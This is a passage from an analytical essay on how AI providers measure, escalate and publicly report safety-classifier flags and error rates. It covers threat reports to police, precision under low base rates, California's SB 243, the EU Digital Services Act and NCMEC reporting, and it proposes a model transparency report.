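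There may be other cases. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article, which reports that at least three such conversations have reached the police since August.

Each report involved at least two thresholds, one for sending the messages to a reviewer and one for calling the police. Anthropic has published neither. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies don't specify who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that don't meet it, but doesn't argue that the company should have stayed silent.

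Asking a chatbot how its operator handles review doesn't help. Brinsa describes a November 2026 study in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno asked models from Anthropic, Baidu and Meta about this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know Anthropic's thresholds for review. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 said human moderators review threats of violence in real time, but under the terms for a preview of Baidu's chatbot, the operator isn't required to review anything.

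Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on the label. If the label is "the user wrote a threat", the flag in the Florida case was correct as long as the user wrote the messages, but it may have been wrong if the label is "the user intends to attack someone". The Florida law covers the written threat, so a person who never intended an attack could face prison after a classifier correctly flags their message as a threat.

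Suppose that 10,000 users write explicit threats of mass violence in a year, and ten of them intend to act. A classifier that identified every threat without error would have a precision of 0.1% for planned attacks. If reviewers then reported 50 of these users to the police, including eight of the ten, their precision would be 16%, but they would miss two dangerous people and report 42 harmless ones, with serious consequences for those 42. Reviewers may also disagree with a classifier about what a message says. When two of the researchers who studied delusional chat logs read every message that their model had flagged for violent thoughts, they confirmed only 62%.

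Under the threshold rule, if a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken report, the provider should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. With no further information, that means reporting all 10,000. Few people would accept this, and the police couldn't investigate so many reports without neglecting the ones that mattered. The rule treats each decision separately, so it doesn't account for how one mistaken report can make the next more harmful. It also leaves out any right people have not to face armed officers because of a small statistical risk.

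Delay can also be an error. More than three days passed between the San Francisco messages and Anthropic's call to the police. If the man had meant what he wrote, a correct flag might have come too late to help.

### What the law makes providers count

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. As enacted, the law also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the law doesn't require them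 to report error rates or how many people use the service.

The number of helpline referrals depends on the enforcement threshold the operator sets. Showing someone a helpline number by mistake does little harm, so a careful operator will set the threshold low. If the conversations in the earlier example were about suicide, an operator with a 2% threshold would issue 5,600 referrals and one with a 50% threshold would issue 600 from identical traffic. The more careful operator would appear to have about nine times as many suicidal users. One person might also receive several referrals, so the count can't be compared with a share of users, such as OpenAI's estimates of mental distress.

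The European Union's Digital Services Act covers errors more directly. Article 15 requires online intermediaries, apart from small companies, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Services that the European Commission has designated as very large must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which could reveal that a classifier is much less accurate in Hungarian than in English.

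The Act doesn't define "rate of error". A provider could plausibly give any of the five figures below for the first classifier in the running example, which flags 900 of 1,000 violations and 9,990 innocent conversations. The last figure assumes that 5% of wrongly flagged users appeal and win.

| Possible meaning of "rate of error" | Result |
|---|---:|
| Share of all labels that are wrong | 1.0% |
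| Share of innocent conversations flagged | 1.0% |
| Share of violations missed | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 92% |
| Share of flags reversed on appeal | 4.6% |

Two providers with rates of 1% and 92% could be running the same classifier. The share of decisions reversed on appeal is the easiest measure to collect, but it depends heavily on how many people appeal, and nobody appeals against a violation that the classifier missed. The Commission adopted common templates for these reports in 2024. The templates make the reports easier to read side by side, but they can't ensure that two companies' reviewers would label the same conversation the same way.

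How far the Act applies to chatbots depends on the feature. It covers search engines and services that carry or store information for their users, and it defines content moderation as action against material "provided by recipients of the service". An image a user uploads or a conversation a user publishes through a shared link fits this definition fairly well. A reply the model writes fits much less well, although harmful replies are a large part of what AI providers monitor. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Even if the search feature is designated, an accuracy figure for it would not necessarily cover private conversations.

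American law requires providers to report apparent child abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but they have no general duty to look for it, so a company that searches harder will report more. ROOST notes that a small group of companies sends the vast majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers send few or none.

The number of reports also depends on each company's reporting rules. In a report on the first half of 2025, OpenAI said that it may submit several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. According to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the video-generation company permanently bans anyone who breaks its rule against sexual content involving children, but reports them to NCMEC only "where appropriate". A difference between two companies' totals therefore can't show on its own which company's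 users are more likely to share abuse material, because it could also reflect the number of users, what they can upload, how well each company detects abuse, when it decides to report or how often it reports the same case.

### What a comparable report would contain

A useful report would let readers recalculate the published rate and see how far off it could be. This one uses the running example, with 10,000 human labels split between flagged and unflagged conversations.

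| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The full policy and the classifier's instructions, with version numbers |
| Conversations covered | A random sample of 1,000,000 from September, excluding business accounts |
| Unit | Conversations, each counted once |
| Flags | 10,890 (1.09%) |
| Human labels | 190 violations among 2,300 flagged conversations; one among 7,700 unflagged |
| Agreement between people | How often two reviewers, working separately, both marked the same conversation as a violation |
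| Corrected rate | 0.10%, give or take about 0.03 percentage points |
| Changes since the last report | Flags from the old and new classifiers on the same conversations |
| Actions | Separate totals for blocks, reviews, bans and reports to authorities, with successful appeals |

The row of human labels matters most, because readers can use it to work out that about 8% of flags are correct and that the estimate of missed cases depends on a single conversation. A provider whose privacy rules prevent anyone from reading ordinary conversations could not fill in this row, but it could say so and publish a range of estimates from several classifiers instead.

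Two providers could complete every row and still count different things, because each may define harassment or self-harm in its own way. They could reduce this problem by also running the same openly available classifier, with the same agreed policy, on samples of their own traffic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models could be used for this because they accept any written policy. Each provider would still need its own human labels, since the shared classifier might make more mistakes on one company's traffic than on the other's.

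A shared test set would show which classifier is better at the same task. ROOST says OpenAI, in its card, calls for independent tests of this kind for child abuse material, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of such tools. The results would help organisations choose a classifier, but they wouldn't show how common abuse is on any platform.

One reasonable objection to publishing so much is that someone who knows the exact rules and threshold can adjust a request until it passes. For weapons, a provider might give the detailed rules only to an independent auditor and publish the error rates, which are much less helpful to an attacker. Another objection is cost, since a large provider can pay for 10,000 labels in every category, while a start-up may not be able to. ROOST warns that stricter regulation without better tools could leave only established companies able to comply,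 so a small provider might reasonably report fewer categories or wider margins.

Companies also fear that disclosure will bring criticism or legal liability. OpenAI's card showed that the classifier performed poorly on images of Black children, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether rival products do better, because their developers publish no model cards. To make such gaps visible, ROOST's free review software, Coop, displays a model card for every outside classifier it offers and leaves the fields empty if the developer has published nothing.
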